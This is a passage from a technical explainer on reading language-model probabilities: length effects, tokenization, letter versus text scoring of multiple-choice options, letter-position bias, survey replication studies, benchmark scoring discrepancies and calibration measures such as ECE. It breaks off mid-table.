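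Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, found the same trend in much longer texts. They used a small Qwen base model to score 16,000 solutions to mathematics problems, written by four reasoning models and often around 10,000 tokens or longer. The mean log-probability rose steadily from the start of the solutions to the end, and longer solutions had higher averages. Because of such differences between positions, *MesaNet* (2025) compares models position by position as well as over whole texts.

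The evidence on length normalisation is mixed, and whether it helps can depend on the task. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) concludes that it removes only part of the length bias in probability-based measures of uncertainty. In *TokUR* (2025), it made log-likelihood worse at detecting incorrect solutions on three sets of maths problems. Length alone was a competitive predictor of errors there, which suggests that longer solutions were more often wrong and that normalisation removed useful information.

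### Phrasing outweighs the conclusion

The sequence probability of an explanation has two parts. If the string y expresses the answer a, then

log P(y | x) = log P(a | x) + log P(y | x, a)

The first term on the right is the log-probability of the conclusion. The second is the log-probability of this wording among all the ways the model might express that conclusion.

In the 200-token example, the log-probability of the whole string is −44.6. If the model reaches the conclusion in 80% of its replies, the conclusion accounts for −0.2 of this, and the wording for the other −44.4. Even if the model reaches the conclusion in only 1% of replies, the conclusion accounts for −4.6, or about a tenth of the total.

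An experimenter who compares the log-probabilities of two explanations is therefore mostly comparing their style. If the model gives one conclusion a probability of 80% and the other 1%, their natural log-probabilities differ by 4.4. A difference in style that lowers the probability per token from 0.80 to 0.76 adds up to 10.3 over 200 tokens, which is more than enough to hide the difference between the conclusions.

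Wang and colleagues give examples of stock phrases that contribute much of a reasoning step's total log-probability. In one eight-token step that begins "But again", those two words have log-probabilities of −6.69 and −4.38. They account for 64% of the step's total of −17.2, although they only signal a change of direction.

Another step with the same opening is 67 tokens long. Its average log-probability is −0.41, compared with −2.15 for the short step, because the unlikely opening makes up a smaller part of it. Its total is about −27, which makes the full string tens of thousands of times less likely than the short step. The average and the total therefore rank the two steps in opposite orders, and neither ranking depends on which step contains better reasoning.

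Some developers choose training data by selecting the solutions with the highest average log-probability, on the theory that these suit the model best. Wang and colleagues found that this favours solutions with long steps. When they left the first token of each step out of the average, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the selected solutions had an average test score of 44.6, up from 31.4 with the plain average.

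The first token of a whole reply is also a poor guide to its conclusion. Its probabilities would give the full answer distribution if every affirmative reply to the family question began with "Yes" and every negative one with "No", but explanations often begin with a word such as "The". Shi and colleagues observed that the opening tokens of the solutions in their study had high probabilities because models learn common openings such as "To solve this problem".

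An explanation's first token is informative about its conclusion only if that token is more common before one conclusion than before another. Suppose 80% of a model's explanations support "yes", and 30% of the explanations for each answer begin with "The". Then 80% of the explanations that begin with "The" also support "yes", so the token doesn't help predict the answer. If "The" began 35% of the explanations for "yes" and 30% of those for "no", that share would rise only to 82%.

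An experimenter can make the first-token method possible again by asking for the conclusion before the explanation. The measured probabilities then describe only the conclusions the model gives before any reasoning.

### Several ways to split one string

The product rule gives the probability of one sequence of tokens, but the same text can correspond to many sequences. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova et al., 2023) illustrates this with a vocabulary of six tokens: a, b, c, ab, ca and cab. The text "cab" can be a single token, c + ab, ca + b, or c + a + b. The tokenizer always produces the same one, called the standard tokenization, but the model also gives some probability to the others.

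Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argued that the probability of a text should be the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenizations. Computing that sum exactly is rarely feasible. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, found that their abstract has more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations under Llama 2's vocabulary. They also proved that computing the sum is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

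Researchers instead estimate the sum by sampling. Cao and Rimell sampled 128 tokenizations per document, using models they had trained on news articles. Counting the alternatives lowered perplexity by up to 1.9% on scientific abstracts, by 0.9% on German web pages, and by less on news. Chirkova and colleagues tested two other models and found that the log-likelihood usually changed by less than 0.5%, and by about 2% at most.

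For the 200-token explanation, a 0.5% change in the log-probability of −44.6 makes the text 1.25 times as likely. Summing over wordings matters far more, because it can raise the probability from 4 × 10⁻²⁰ to 0.8. Using Llama 2 and Gemma 3 models, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* that the standard tokenization accounts for most of a text's probability.

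For rare words, the standard tokenization can be less probable than another. Geh and colleagues found that a Gemma model assigned 51.8% of the probability of "tongueless" to the split "tongue" and "less", and 47.4% to the standard three-token version. For "Hypnopaturist", the standard tokenization had only 0.04%.

*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) shows that if software scores only the standard tokenization of each text, the probabilities of all possible texts can sum to less than one, because the model assigns some probability to nonstandard tokenizations.

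### The likeliest string may be untypical

The most probable string can be atypical. For 200 tosses of the biased coin from earlier, which lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence is all heads, with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. But about 95% of attempts produce a sequence with between 107 and 133 heads. Each of those sequences is less likely than 200 heads, but there are vastly more of them.

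A well-known example comes from machine translation before large language models. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) looked for the most likely German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. They could not score every candidate, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token strings than there are atoms in the observable universe. But adding tokens to a string can only lower its probability, so once a partial translation was less likely than a complete one they had already found, they could discard it and every translation that began with it.

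For 51.8% of the sentences, the most likely translation was the empty string, meaning the model stops immediately. A stronger model reduced this to 25.8%. Translation systems normally used beam search, an approximate method that extends only a few of the most promising partial translations at each step. With a beam of 10, beam search never returned an empty translation, because it failed to find the most likely output in those cases. It scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while exact search, which always finds the most likely translation, scored 2.1.

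Stahlberg and Byrne blamed a flaw in the models, a bias towards short translations. An empty output can be the most probable single output even if a model rarely produces it, because the probability of a translation is the product of its token probabilities. If stopping immediately has a probability of 0.1%, it is more probable than any 30-token translation in which each token has a probability of 0.75, since that translation has a probability of about 0.02%. The model would still write a translation in 999 cases out of 1,000.

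Length normalisation fixed the length of the translations but not their quality. On the part of the test set where the comparison was feasible, exact search with normalisation scored 36.4, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne described such corrections as heuristics with no justification in probability theory. Their percentages come from small translation models from 2019 and do not apply to current systems.

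### When sequence probability is the right measure

Sequence probability is the right measure when the exact string matters. Researchers who study copyright and privacy, for example, want to know whether a model will reproduce a particular passage from its training data. Cooper and colleagues divide a passage into a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation and calculate the probability that the model produces that continuation.

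A model can score an existing 100-token continuation by processing all its tokens in one run, which returns the probabilities at every position. Writing the continuation would take a separate run for each token. Pohl and colleagues measured both on Llama and Gemma models and found that the advantage of scoring over writing grows with the length of the text.

Using top-k sampling with the 40 most likely tokens, Cooper and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 model had a 14.31% probability, about one in seven, of producing the exact continuation of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Such probabilities are easy to interpret. In the web article *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues explain that a passage with a probability of 0.5 should appear about once in two samples, and one with a probability of 0.002 about once in 500.

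The difficulty returns when near copies count, because the probability is spread over many versions of the text. The most likely continuation of the Gatsby passage has a probability of 14.77% and differs from the book only in ending with an ellipsis instead of a full stop. This version, the exact text and a third version at 6.71% have a combined probability of 35.79%. All the versions within five token edits of the original have a combined probability of at least 71.6%, so the exact text accounts for at most a fifth of the probability of producing a near copy.

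There are too many near copies to add up their probabilities exactly. Replacing up to two of the 50 tokens gives more than 10¹² strings, and allowing five edits, including insertions and deletions, gives far more. Sampling can estimate the total, but Cooper and colleagues calculate that reliably estimating a probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples, which agrees with the standard error formula given earlier.

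One proposed method that takes less compute is a form of beam search. It keeps the 20 most likely partial continuations at each step and extends each with its 40 most likely next tokens. At the end, it adds up the probabilities of the continuations it found that are close enough to the original. The sum is a lower bound because the search can miss some near copies. The search takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples.

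With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this method identified 1,606 Gatsby passages whose probability reached a threshold of 0.1% only when near copies were counted. For 1,289 of them, the exact text had a probability of zero, because top-k sampling rules out any string containing a token that isn't among the 40 most likely at that point. In one example, a version that differed from the original only by a space next to a dash had a probability of 77.7%.

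The shortcut depends on the text being memorized. A 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% can depart from the model's most likely token at most nine times, so a narrow search finds most of the important variants. When a model composes a new explanation, it usually spreads probability over far more continuations.

There is also no simple test for whether two explanations count as the same. Software can count the token edits between them, but a single edit, such as inserting "not", can reverse a conclusion. Two explanations can also reach the same conclusion with almost no words in common.

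### Matters of principle and matters of cost

Unlimited computing power would solve some of these problems. A fast enough machine could score every tokenization and every near copy of a passage, and list enough explanations to reach any desired coverage. In practice, sampling can estimate all these totals, but rarer conclusions require more replies. At 200 tokens per reply, the 100 replies that are enough for a common conclusion total 20,000 tokens. The 9,900 replies calculated earlier for an answer with a true share of 1% total about 2 million.

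Other problems would remain even with unlimited computing power and precision. The probability of one string is different from the probability of its conclusion, which is the sum over all wordings that express that conclusion. Averaging per token doesn't convert one into the other, and neither does finding the most likely string. Even the exact probability of a first token such as "The" is uninformative about the conclusion. To compute the full sum, a person or another model would first have to judge which texts express the same conclusion.

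## Experiments on scoring options by their letter or by their text

An experimenter can score each option of a multiple-choice question by the probability of its letter or of its full text, which is usually a few words long. The two methods often pick different answers, and neither is a reliable measure of the model's answer distribution without further checks.

### Scoring the full text

Text scoring is the older practice. The experimenter shows the model the question without the options, then calculates the sequence probability of each option as a continuation. For the family question, the prompt would be "How important is family in your life? Answer:", and the software would score "Very important", "Fairly important" and the other two options. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used this method, and most developers of large models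 then adopted it.

As with longer replies, raw log-probabilities favour short options. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research lab that maintains widely used evaluation software, describes four ways to score an option:

- Raw sum: add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The software reports the resulting accuracy as "acc".
- Per token: divide the sum by the number of tokens.
- Per byte: divide the sum by the number of bytes, which for plain English text is the number of characters. The software reports this as "acc_norm".
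- Prior correction: subtract the log-probability that the option has without the question.

EleutherAI leaves the per-token score out of its software because the score depends on the tokenizer. Two models could assign the same probability to every text and still get different per-token scores.

Suppose option X is a 12-letter word that is one token in the model's vocabulary. Its log-probability is −3.0 after the question and −5.0 without it. Option Y has four tokens and 20 characters, and its log-probability is −6.0 after the question and −7.0 without it.

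| Method | Score of X | Score of Y | Choice | Share of X after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | −3.0 | −6.0 | X | 95.3% |
| Per token | −3.0 | −1.5 | Y | 18.2% |
| Per byte | −0.25 | −0.30 | X | 51.2% |
| Prior correction | +2.0 | +1.0 | X | 73.1% |

The last column exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one. The share of X ranges from 18% to 95%, although the model's probabilities are the same in every row. Only the raw sum gives a real conditional probability, which is how often the model writes X given that it writes exactly one of these two strings. Even that probability describes only the 5.2% of the model's replies that the two strings cover.

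The GPT-3 researchers used the per-token score for most tasks, but used the prior correction for three science and reading tests. EleutherAI notes that the only reason they gave was that it improved the results. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating models, instead fixes the method for each test in advance. It specifies the prior correction for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. Because the correction requires extra computation, OLMES avoids it elsewhere unless there is a strong reason to use it.

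Researchers who study base models and new model designs still score the full text of each option. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) uses the average log-probability per token for 14 models on 12 benchmarks. *LUMOS* (2026) uses the exponential of this average, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, to measure how strongly a model favours an answer. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) reports accuracy under both raw and per-token scoring, so that readers don't treat either number as definitive when options differ in length.

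### Surface form competition

Scoring options by their full text also suffers from surface form competition. If the correct option is "PC", any probability that the model puts on "computer" doesn't count towards it. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term and illustrated it with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a model is much more likely to write "bathtub", which isn't an option, so "whirlpool bath" can score lower than a wrong option with a common name.

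The wording of an option can change which option scores highest. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A."

Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing out how likely the wording is in general:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | domain premise)

The domain premise is a short neutral text that signals the kind of answer the task needs. For CommonsenseQA it is "? the answer is:", and for questions about causes it is "because". Each task has its own premise because the models' estimates for a text with no context varied wildly. An option scores well if it is much more likely after the question than after the premise alone, even if its wording is rare.

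They tested the correction on 16 sets of questions with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. Depending on the model, it was the best method or tied for best on between 62.5% and 87% of the sets. The results for the largest GPT-3 model show how much the ranking of methods depends on the test:

| Test | Raw sum | Per token | Prior correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
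| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

In HellaSwag, the model has to pick the best continuation of a passage. Many of the wrong options are machine-written sentences that sound odd even without the passage, so how natural an option sounds is a useful clue, and the correction removes it. In ARC-Easy, the correct answers are often stock phrases from science lessons, and the correction penalises these too.

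Holtzman and colleagues reversed a set of cause-and-effect questions to test whether competition between wordings was responsible. In the original version, the model scores "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as continuations of "The bar closed because". In the reversed version, it scores "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The scored string is the same for both options, so their wordings can't compete. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original version, making the option about 55 times less likely. In the reversed version, the log-probability stayed at about −12.

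They concluded that competition is the main reason the raw and per-token scores do worse. The accuracy figures support this less clearly. Raw scoring improved on the reversed questions for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and got worse for three. The largest model's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while the correction reached 89.2% on the original questions. The reversed sentences are probably less natural, which may hide some of the benefit.

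### When lost probability cannot change the choice

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, objected that an accuracy gain doesn't prove that competition was the problem. They measured instead how much probability could have gone to other wordings. This amount can't exceed one minus the coverage, where coverage now means the total probability of the listed option texts. In the worst case, all of it belongs to synonyms of the second most likely option. Competition therefore cannot change the choice if

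1 − coverage < P(most likely option) − P(second most likely option)

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 55% and "puddle" 35%. Adding all of the remaining 10% to "puddle" would raise it to only 45%, still below "whirlpool bath". In the example with options X and Y, about 95% of the probability is on other strings and X leads by less than 5 points, so competition could easily have changed the result.

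The condition makes the choice reliable, but the percentages remain uncertain. Based on the range given earlier, the true share of "whirlpool bath" could still be anywhere from 55% to 65%.

Wiegreffe and colleagues then tried to raise coverage on three tests with six models, including GPT-3 and OPT 30B, an open base model. Listing the options in the prompt raised coverage greatly. With lettered options and one worked example, coverage on the letters was close to 100% for every model. With the options listed and two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' choices.

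Higher coverage did not reliably bring higher accuracy. OPT 30B and curie, a smaller GPT-3 model, were most accurate when the prompt contained only the question, even though their coverage was lowest with that prompt. The largest GPT-3 base model's accuracy stayed about the same as its coverage rose. Coverage and accuracy rose together only for two stronger models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003.

A further experiment on MMLU helps explain this. Showing the models the options without the question raised average coverage from 0% to 67%, but accuracy stayed between 24% and 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the question raised coverage by only 3 percentage points but accuracy by 12. A model can learn which strings are acceptable from the list of options alone. Coverage mostly measures whether it has learned this, and is a poor measure of whether its replies are right.

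The prior correction always helped when the prompt left out the options, but it usually lowered the accuracy of the strongest models. Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that it lowers the score of options that answer many different questions, even where they are right, because those options have a high prior. They advise giving base models the question alone and applying the correction, and giving instruction-tuned models lettered options without the correction. The corrected scores can exceed one, so they are unsuitable as an answer distribution.

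### Whether models connect letters to options

Scoring options by their letter avoids the problems of length and wording, and it needs one run per question instead of one or two per option. But the model has to do an extra step. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) gives the example of a question about the colour of corn, with "yellow" as option A. The model must work out that the answer is yellow and then match it to the letter A. Researchers call the ability to do this second step symbol binding.

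Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, showed that GPT-3 often failed to connect an option's letter with its text. For one question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, GPT-3 chose A, meaning pizza. When they reversed the order, it still chose A, which now meant French beans.

To measure the ability, they presented each question with its options in every possible order and recorded how often the model chose its most frequent answer. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways. A model that always answers A scores 25%, because each option comes first in six of the 24 orders. A model that chooses the same option every time, wherever it appears, scores 100%, even if that option is wrong. On 100 science questions, GPT-2 scored close to 25%. The largest InstructGPT model and Codex, a version of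 GPT-3 trained further on computer code, each scored about twice as high as GPT-3.

Accuracy followed the same pattern. On OpenBookQA, GPT-3 answered 41.4% of questions correctly by letter and 57.4% by text with the prior correction. Codex answered 83.0% correctly by letter and 65.6% by text. Across 20 datasets, with several worked examples, Codex scored an average of 9.7 points higher by letter than by whichever text method did best. Scoring by text was more accurate on four datasets, three of which tend to have very short options, so length and wording matter less.

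Robinson and colleagues also randomly changed the case of letters in the options. This lowered accuracy by an average of 12.4 points with text scoring and 1.3 points with letter scoring. The changes didn't affect the options' meaning, so text scoring must depend a lot on how ordinary an option's text looks.

The advantage of showing the options remains large in newer models. *HEAD-QA v2* (Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2025) tested four open instruction-tuned models on questions from Spanish exams for health professionals. On the English version, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answered 83.15% of questions correctly when it saw numbered options and wrote the number of its choice, but only 54.15% with per-token text scoring. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 70.43% to 45.25%.

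Correa-Guillén and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the way text scoring considers each option separately, so the model can't compare or eliminate options. But their comparison also compares written answers with probabilities and uses only one normalisation. In Robinson and colleagues' tests on OpenBookQA, the prior correction beat length normalisation by 9 to 14 points, so a different text-scoring method might have narrowed the 29-point gap.

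### Preference for certain letters

A model that connects letters to options can still prefer some letters. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found such preferences across 20 models. They selected 1,000 MMLU questions so that each letter was correct 250 times. The 30-billion-parameter Llama 1 model chose A for 34.6% of the questions and D for 15.8%. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo chose C most often, for 32.3%.

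These preferences can change a test score substantially. The Llama model scored 53.1% on MMLU with the options in their original order. Its score rose to 68.2% when Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer to A, and fell to 41.2% when they moved them all to D.

The cause could be the letter itself or the position of the option, since A normally comes first. To separate the two, the researchers assigned the letters to positions at random, and in another test removed them. They calculated gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy separately for questions with each correct letter, and measured the imbalance as the standard deviation of the four accuracies. On MMLU it was 5.5 points with normal labels, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. A preference for positions would have remained after the letters were removed, so the letters were the main cause for this model. Results for other models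 were less consistent, and the imbalance grew slightly for two Llama 2 models on two of the tests.

Removing the letters is rarely a good solution, because scoring the text of the options instead usually lowers accuracy. Training is another approach, and *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) reports that Llama 2 models became less biased when training improved their ability to connect letters to options.

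Scoring options by letter doesn't remove every effect of length either. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested models that answer questions about images. They wrote long and short versions of the same options and varied which options were long. The table gives two models' accuracy at identifying birds from descriptions that didn't name the species.

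| Model | All options long | All options short | Only the correct one short | Only the correct one long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 62.8% | 45.2% | 92.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.3% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 80.0% |

Atabuzzaman and colleagues use the first column as the baseline for both of the last two. But a short description also contains less information, so the column where all options are short is a fairer baseline for a short correct option. Against that baseline, GPT-4o lost almost 18 points when the wrong options were longer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost none. Both models gained when only the correct option was long. The arithmetic of sequence probability can't explain this preference for long options, because a raw sum would favour short ones.

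### Averaging over orderings

The usual remedy for letter and position preferences is to ask the question with the options in several orders, find each option's probability under whichever letter it has, and average:

P̄(option) = (1/m) Σₖ P(letter of that option in order k)

where m is the number of orders. Using every order is expensive, since five options already have 120. Zheng and colleagues used cyclic orders instead: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each option then has each letter exactly once, and four options need four runs.

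Suppose a question has the options "Yes" and "No". With "Yes" as option A, the model gives A 90% and B 10%. With "No" as option A, it gives A 60% and B 40%. The probability of "Yes" is therefore 90% in the first order and 40% in the second, with an average of 65%.

Zheng and colleagues' own method, PriDe, needs fewer runs. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's general preference for that letter, multiplied by its preference for the option:

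P(letter) ∝ P(preference for the letter) × P(preference for the option)

1. On a small sample of questions, perhaps 5%, run every cyclic order.
2. For each of these questions, average the log-probability of each letter over the orders. Every option has had every letter once, so the options' influence cancels out. Convert the averages back to probabilities that sum to one.
3. Average these letter preferences over the sample.
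4. Run each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by the preference for that letter, and rescale.

In the example, step 2 gives a preference of 78.6% for A and 21.4% for B. Dividing the first order's 90% and 10% by these numbers and rescaling gives "Yes" a probability of 71.0%. The second order gives the same result. With four options and a 5% sample, the procedure takes an average of 1.15 runs per question instead of four.

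The first corrected value, 65%, is how often the model would say "Yes" if someone shuffled the options before each conversation. The second, 71%, estimates how often it would say "Yes" if it had no preference between letters, and relies on the assumption that the two preferences multiply. With a fixed prompt, the probability of "Yes" is 90% in one order and 40% in the other, so to describe a product that always shows the options in the same order, a researcher should report the uncorrected number for that order.

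PriDe also depends on a stable letter preference. Zheng and colleagues found that an estimate from one subject transferred reasonably well to others, but worked examples in the prompt could change which letters a model preferred. The Llama model avoided C when given no examples and favoured it when given five. An experimenter who changes the prompt therefore needs a new estimate.

These preferences were measured in models from 2023 and earlier, and may not be the same size in current ones. A simple check is to reverse the order of the options and run each question again.

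### Survey answers in shuffled order

Letter preferences are especially harmful in surveys, where no answer is correct and the result is the percentage for each answer. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner used the first-token method to ask 43 models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and GPT-4, 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey.

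With the options in their original order, the spread of a base model's answers barely depended on what the question asked. The base models' answers were about as spread out on the question about sex, which splits people almost evenly, as on whether the person had given birth in the past 12 months, to which most people answer "no". When the researchers varied the order of the options, all the models substantially favoured whichever option was labelled A, and this preference was particularly strong in the smaller models.

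To remove the effect of such preferences, they averaged each option's probability over all orders, or over a sample of them when there were too many. The base models' answers became almost uniform on every question. The instruction-tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were still closer to uniform than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but its answers were nearer to the census than to uniform on only six of the 25 questions.

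This offers another explanation for Santurkar and colleagues' earlier finding that base models best matched people who were moderate, had lower incomes, or were Protestant or Catholic. In the surveys they used, these groups' answers were the closest to uniform within their categories, so a model that answered at random would appear to represent them best.

However, a uniform average over option orders doesn't show that a model is undecided. On a two-option question, a model that always answers A averages 50/50, and so does a model that gives both options 50% in every order. The first model has failed to connect the letters to the options, so the survey hasn't measured its opinions. Comparing the results for each order distinguishes the two models.

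### One benchmark, three scores

Differences in scoring caused public confusion in 2023, when users noticed that Meta's LLaMA model had a much lower MMLU score on a popular leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. The company that runs the leaderboard investigated. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that ran the same test:

- The original program from the test's creators compared the probabilities of the four letters.
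- HELM, from Stanford University, let the model write and checked whether it produced the correct letter.
- EleutherAI's software, in the version of January 2023, compared the probabilities of full answers, each made up of the letter and the option's text.

| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

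LLaMA scored several points higher than Falcon under the first two programs but lower under the third. GPT-NeoX, the weakest model in the table, was barely better than guessing when scored by letter but reached 33.3% when the score included the text. This fits the experiments on symbol binding, in which weaker models could answer more questions correctly than their choices of letter showed.

The original program and HELM gave similar total scores, but they can disagree on individual questions. Hugging Face describes a case where the correct letter was the most likely of the four, but the most likely token overall was "Zygote". The original program counts this answer as correct, and HELM counts it as wrong. The five worked examples in the standard MMLU prompt help reduce this problem of low coverage.

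EleutherAI's software has since switched to a method that matches the original results. Scores from the same program can still differ, because developers also choose their own prompts. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticizes developers for still reporting scores from non-standard prompting techniques. It publishes results from a standard prompt along with every raw prediction, so readers can check what the model answered on each question.

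## Tests of whether the probabilities match how often the model is right

Every question in a benchmark such as MMLU has a correct option, so researchers can compare a model's probabilities with its accuracy. A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it assigns a probability of 70% are right, and likewise for every other probability. Researchers call the probability of the chosen answer the model's confidence.

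### Expected calibration error

The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Software sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracy(m) − confidence(m)|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 200 questions:

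| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 40 | 45% | 18 | 45% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 50–80% | 60 | 70% | 36 | 60% | 10 points | 3.0 points |
| 80–100% | 100 | 95% | 80 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 points |

The ECE is 10.5 percentage points, or 0.105. This model is overconfident, because its confidence exceeds its accuracy in the upper two bins.

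A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are useful. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can push its ECE towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The model in the table is right 67% of the time. If it gave every answer a confidence of 67%, its ECE would be zero, but the confidences wouldn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

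Two other measures detect this. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Calculated from the average confidence in each bin, the score is 0.216 for the model in the table and 0.221 for the version that always has 67% confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.67 for the model in the table and 0.50, no better than guessing, for the other version. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so it can't detect overconfidence that affects all answers equally.

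ECE values from different papers are often not comparable, because researchers choose different bins and count different predictions. Suppose a model always puts 100% on one of four letters and is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is 0.30 if only the chosen letters count, but 0.15 if all four options count. The ECE falls because three quarters of the predictions are then for the other letters, which get 0% and are correct 10% of the time on average, a gap of only 10 points.

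### Exact readings can be badly calibrated

Token probabilities can match exactly how often a model gives each answer and still be badly calibrated. At temperature 1, the model in the table would give its most confident answers in about 95% of conversations, but only 80% of those answers are right.

Letter probabilities rescaled to sum to one can still be a good guide to which letter is right when most of the model's replies would not have started with a letter. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested base models with a prompt on which their average coverage was only 24%. For a 24-billion-parameter Mistral base model, rescaling made the letter probabilities much better calibrated.

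### Early results on lettered options

An early large study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), came from the AI company Anthropic. It tested base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on MMLU, three other multiple-choice tests and BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. The prompt labeled each answer option with a letter, and the researchers read the probability the model gave each letter.

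The largest models were well calibrated on this format. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. It was not visibly worse on BIG-Bench tasks with low accuracy than on those with high accuracy. The models had to see the options before choosing one, because otherwise they could have split the probability of one answer between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", another case of surface form competition.

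A model can be well calibrated on a list of options just by comparing them with each other. To test whether it could judge each option separately, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell considerably. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and adding 20 worked examples didn't help.

The researchers then asked the models whether a proposed answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". They call the probability of "True" P(True). When the proposed answers came from existing tests, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

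P(True) can also score a long answer with one token, because the model writes a full solution, such as a short computer program, and then judges whether it is right. When the model judged its own answers without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and often close to 50%. Examples improved the calibration, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than the average answer. Showing the model five of its own attempts helped further on short answers, but less on programs and worked mathematics problems.

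The result measures exactly how the model scores one particular text, but not how often the model would write that text or reach the same conclusion.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained the models to predict, from the question alone, how often their own answers would be right. They sampled 30 answers to each question to get the training targets. After training on trivia questions, the predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poor on other tasks. They were uniformly too low on a task that asks for the last word of a passage.

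### Calibration after post-training

Post-training turns a base model into an instruction-tuned or reasoning model. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models after one form of it, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer. These models looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests.

On a question with two options, a temperature of 2.5 lowers a confidence of 95% to 76%. This can bring the number closer to the model's accuracy, but it makes the number a worse description of what the model will say, because a model running at temperature 1 still gives that answer 95% of the time.

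OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed the same loss of calibration in a much more capable model, where post-training raised the ECE of the letter probabilities. The report is now mainly of historical interest, but companies have published little to replace it. As an illustration rather than a complete survey, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of tests, but none reported calibration.

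In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, outside researchers Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) repeated the comparison on six open models, testing base and instruction-tuned versions of each on MMLU. The tuned versions in the table used a chat template, the standard formatting that separates the user's text from the model's.

| Model | Base: accuracy | Base: ECE | Tuned: accuracy | Tuned: ECE |
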